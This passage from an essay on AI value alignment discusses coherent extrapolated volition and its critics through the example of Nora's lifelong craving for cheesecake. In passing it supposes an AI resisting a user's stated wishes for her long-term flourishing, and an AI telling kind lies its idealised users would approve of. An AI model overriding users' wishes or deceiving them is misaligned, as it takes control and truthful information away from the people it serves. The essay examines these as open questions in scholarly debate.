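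The advice about cheesecake is a less settled part of Yudkowsky's proposal than it first appears. He had doubts about the rule before he finished the paper. He worried that if large changes needed so much agreement, people might never improve on the programmers' first design. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore moved the rule to a list of features that a pleasant future might have, and would build it into the first version of the AI only if it didn't make such improvements too difficult.

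Waiting also reduces the gain from preserving the option. In the scores above, that gain was 60 instead of 100, which fits a delay of about 50 years if each year of waiting loses 1% of the remaining gain. If it took 230 years to settle whether cheesecake is a value, the gain would fall to 10. With P at 40%, preserving would then score only 2, compared with 10 for promoting, so the AI should promote cheesecake instead of waiting. Preserving the recipe that long also wouldn't help Nora, the person the AI was trying to help, because she would have died long before the answer came.

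Caution can prolong the uncertainty. If an AI never let anyone live past 120 because no one knows what happens to older brains, no one would ever find out. It could instead let volunteers reach 130 and then 150, with younger people watching for signs of trouble. The volunteers would face some risk, but people would gradually learn how brains behave at older ages.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI researchers concentrate on preventing harm partly because harm is easier to measure and to agree about. The resulting systems may break no rules and still do little to improve anyone's life. The same could happen to an AI that listened to people's future selves only when they objected.

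### Giving up the search for a distant answer

Some writers would avoid these difficulties by not extrapolating so far. Steiner says in his essay *Goodhart* that no indescribably wonderful world is hidden in the strange circumstances where models of our preferences disagree. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down there. If he is right, the AI is wrong to ask for q at all, since there is no hidden fact for that probability to be about.

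Steiner thinks the AI should interpret people the way they want to be interpreted, and that this needs no deeper justification. He also thinks it should be careful about unfamiliar conditions. One commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner accepts that avoiding large changes could be a serious disadvantage for anyone with ambitious plans.

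If medicine one day kept people alive for 300 years, an AI would have to decide how to treat them. It could ask Nora how she wanted it to interpret her cravings. At 40 she might tell it to treat any overwhelming craving as an addiction, and at 300 she might say she had been too young to understand. Steiner's approach doesn't require the AI to discover which answer is right, but the AI still has to decide which one to follow.

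Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that coherent extrapolated volition treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. They see much of Yudkowsky's paper as an attempt to back away from the idea's frightening consequences. In their view, people can disagree about fundamental values forever and still live together, because laws, courts and unwritten norms help them handle conflict. They think an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting. For example, a comedy-writing assistant may swear, but a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not.

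They also point out that many communities refuse to base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals. Such predictions often fail, and they make it easy for people to argue themselves into whatever suits them. Predicting what Nora would want after a thousand years of thinking is an extreme case. On this approach, people who love cheesecake and people who don't would need fair rules for sharing the milk, and nobody would have to decide which group had the better values.

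*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the assumption that reasoning would lead people to agree the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It compares deciding whether to accept this axiom to choosing between different axioms about parallel lines in geometry, and explores an approach to AI safety without it. The guiding image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt rather than seeing some deep truth more clearly.

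These ideas offer good guidance on how people with different values can share a world, but they help much less if everyone develops the same fault. In a society of 900-year-olds who all adored cheesecake, a life devoted to it would be appropriate, and there might be no conflict to resolve. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and say there is no objective standpoint from which what is appropriate matches what is morally good. To tell whether a norm is an improvement or a shared malfunction, people would need some standard besides the norm itself.

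### Help for people as they are

An AI could concentrate on helping people over the next few years. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing as each person defines it, without assuming that everyone's idea of a good life leads to one coherent endpoint. They also want many institutions to oversee the systems. One user might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise an AI to hold them to their long-term goals. For example, Nora could ask hers to remind her about cello practice whenever she reached for another slice. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance the user has agreed to from a system that imposes its designers' goals.

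This works well as long as Nora can say what her long-term goals are. But Laukkonen and colleagues propose that one sign of success is people moving from impulsive desires to reflective ones, and the thousand-year-old Nora could easily pass that test because she has reflected on cheesecake for centuries. They also note that what makes a child flourish differs from what makes an adult flourish, and nobody knows what a person of 900 needs. They leave open when an AI may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the right to define that flourishing. An AI would need answers to both before deciding whether to keep baking cheesecake.

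*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes an approach that relies less on what anyone wants. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent at solving people's problems, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. The AI may not be dishonest to get a better result, and it should refuse if it can find no acceptable way to help. They call these requirements a floor. They object that coherent extrapolated volition still takes what people would want as its standard, so an AI that followed it would deceive people if their idealised selves approved of kind lies, which the floor would forbid.

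They defend the floor by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest advice and predictable rules. An AI can therefore help Nora without knowing whether her desire for cheesecake reflects her values or a malfunction. It could tell her truthfully what so much sugar does to her body, but it could not scare her off with a false story about poison, even if the story would have saved her from a fixation.

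But the floor doesn't determine how much cheesecake Nora should have, because loving it breaks no law and contradicts no fact. Kazeev and Phan let the user's own goal decide what counts as success, which doesn't help much if she wants concerts at 40 and cheesecake at 1,000. They also want AI to serve people's aspirations and not the flaws in their behaviour, and they suggest learning, as one method, what people would prefer if they were accurately informed about the consequences. That is a short extrapolation, and it needs some way to separate aspirations from flaws. For the next few years of Nora's life, the AI could usually ask her which is which, but at 1,000 she might well say that cheesecake was the highest aspiration she had ever had.
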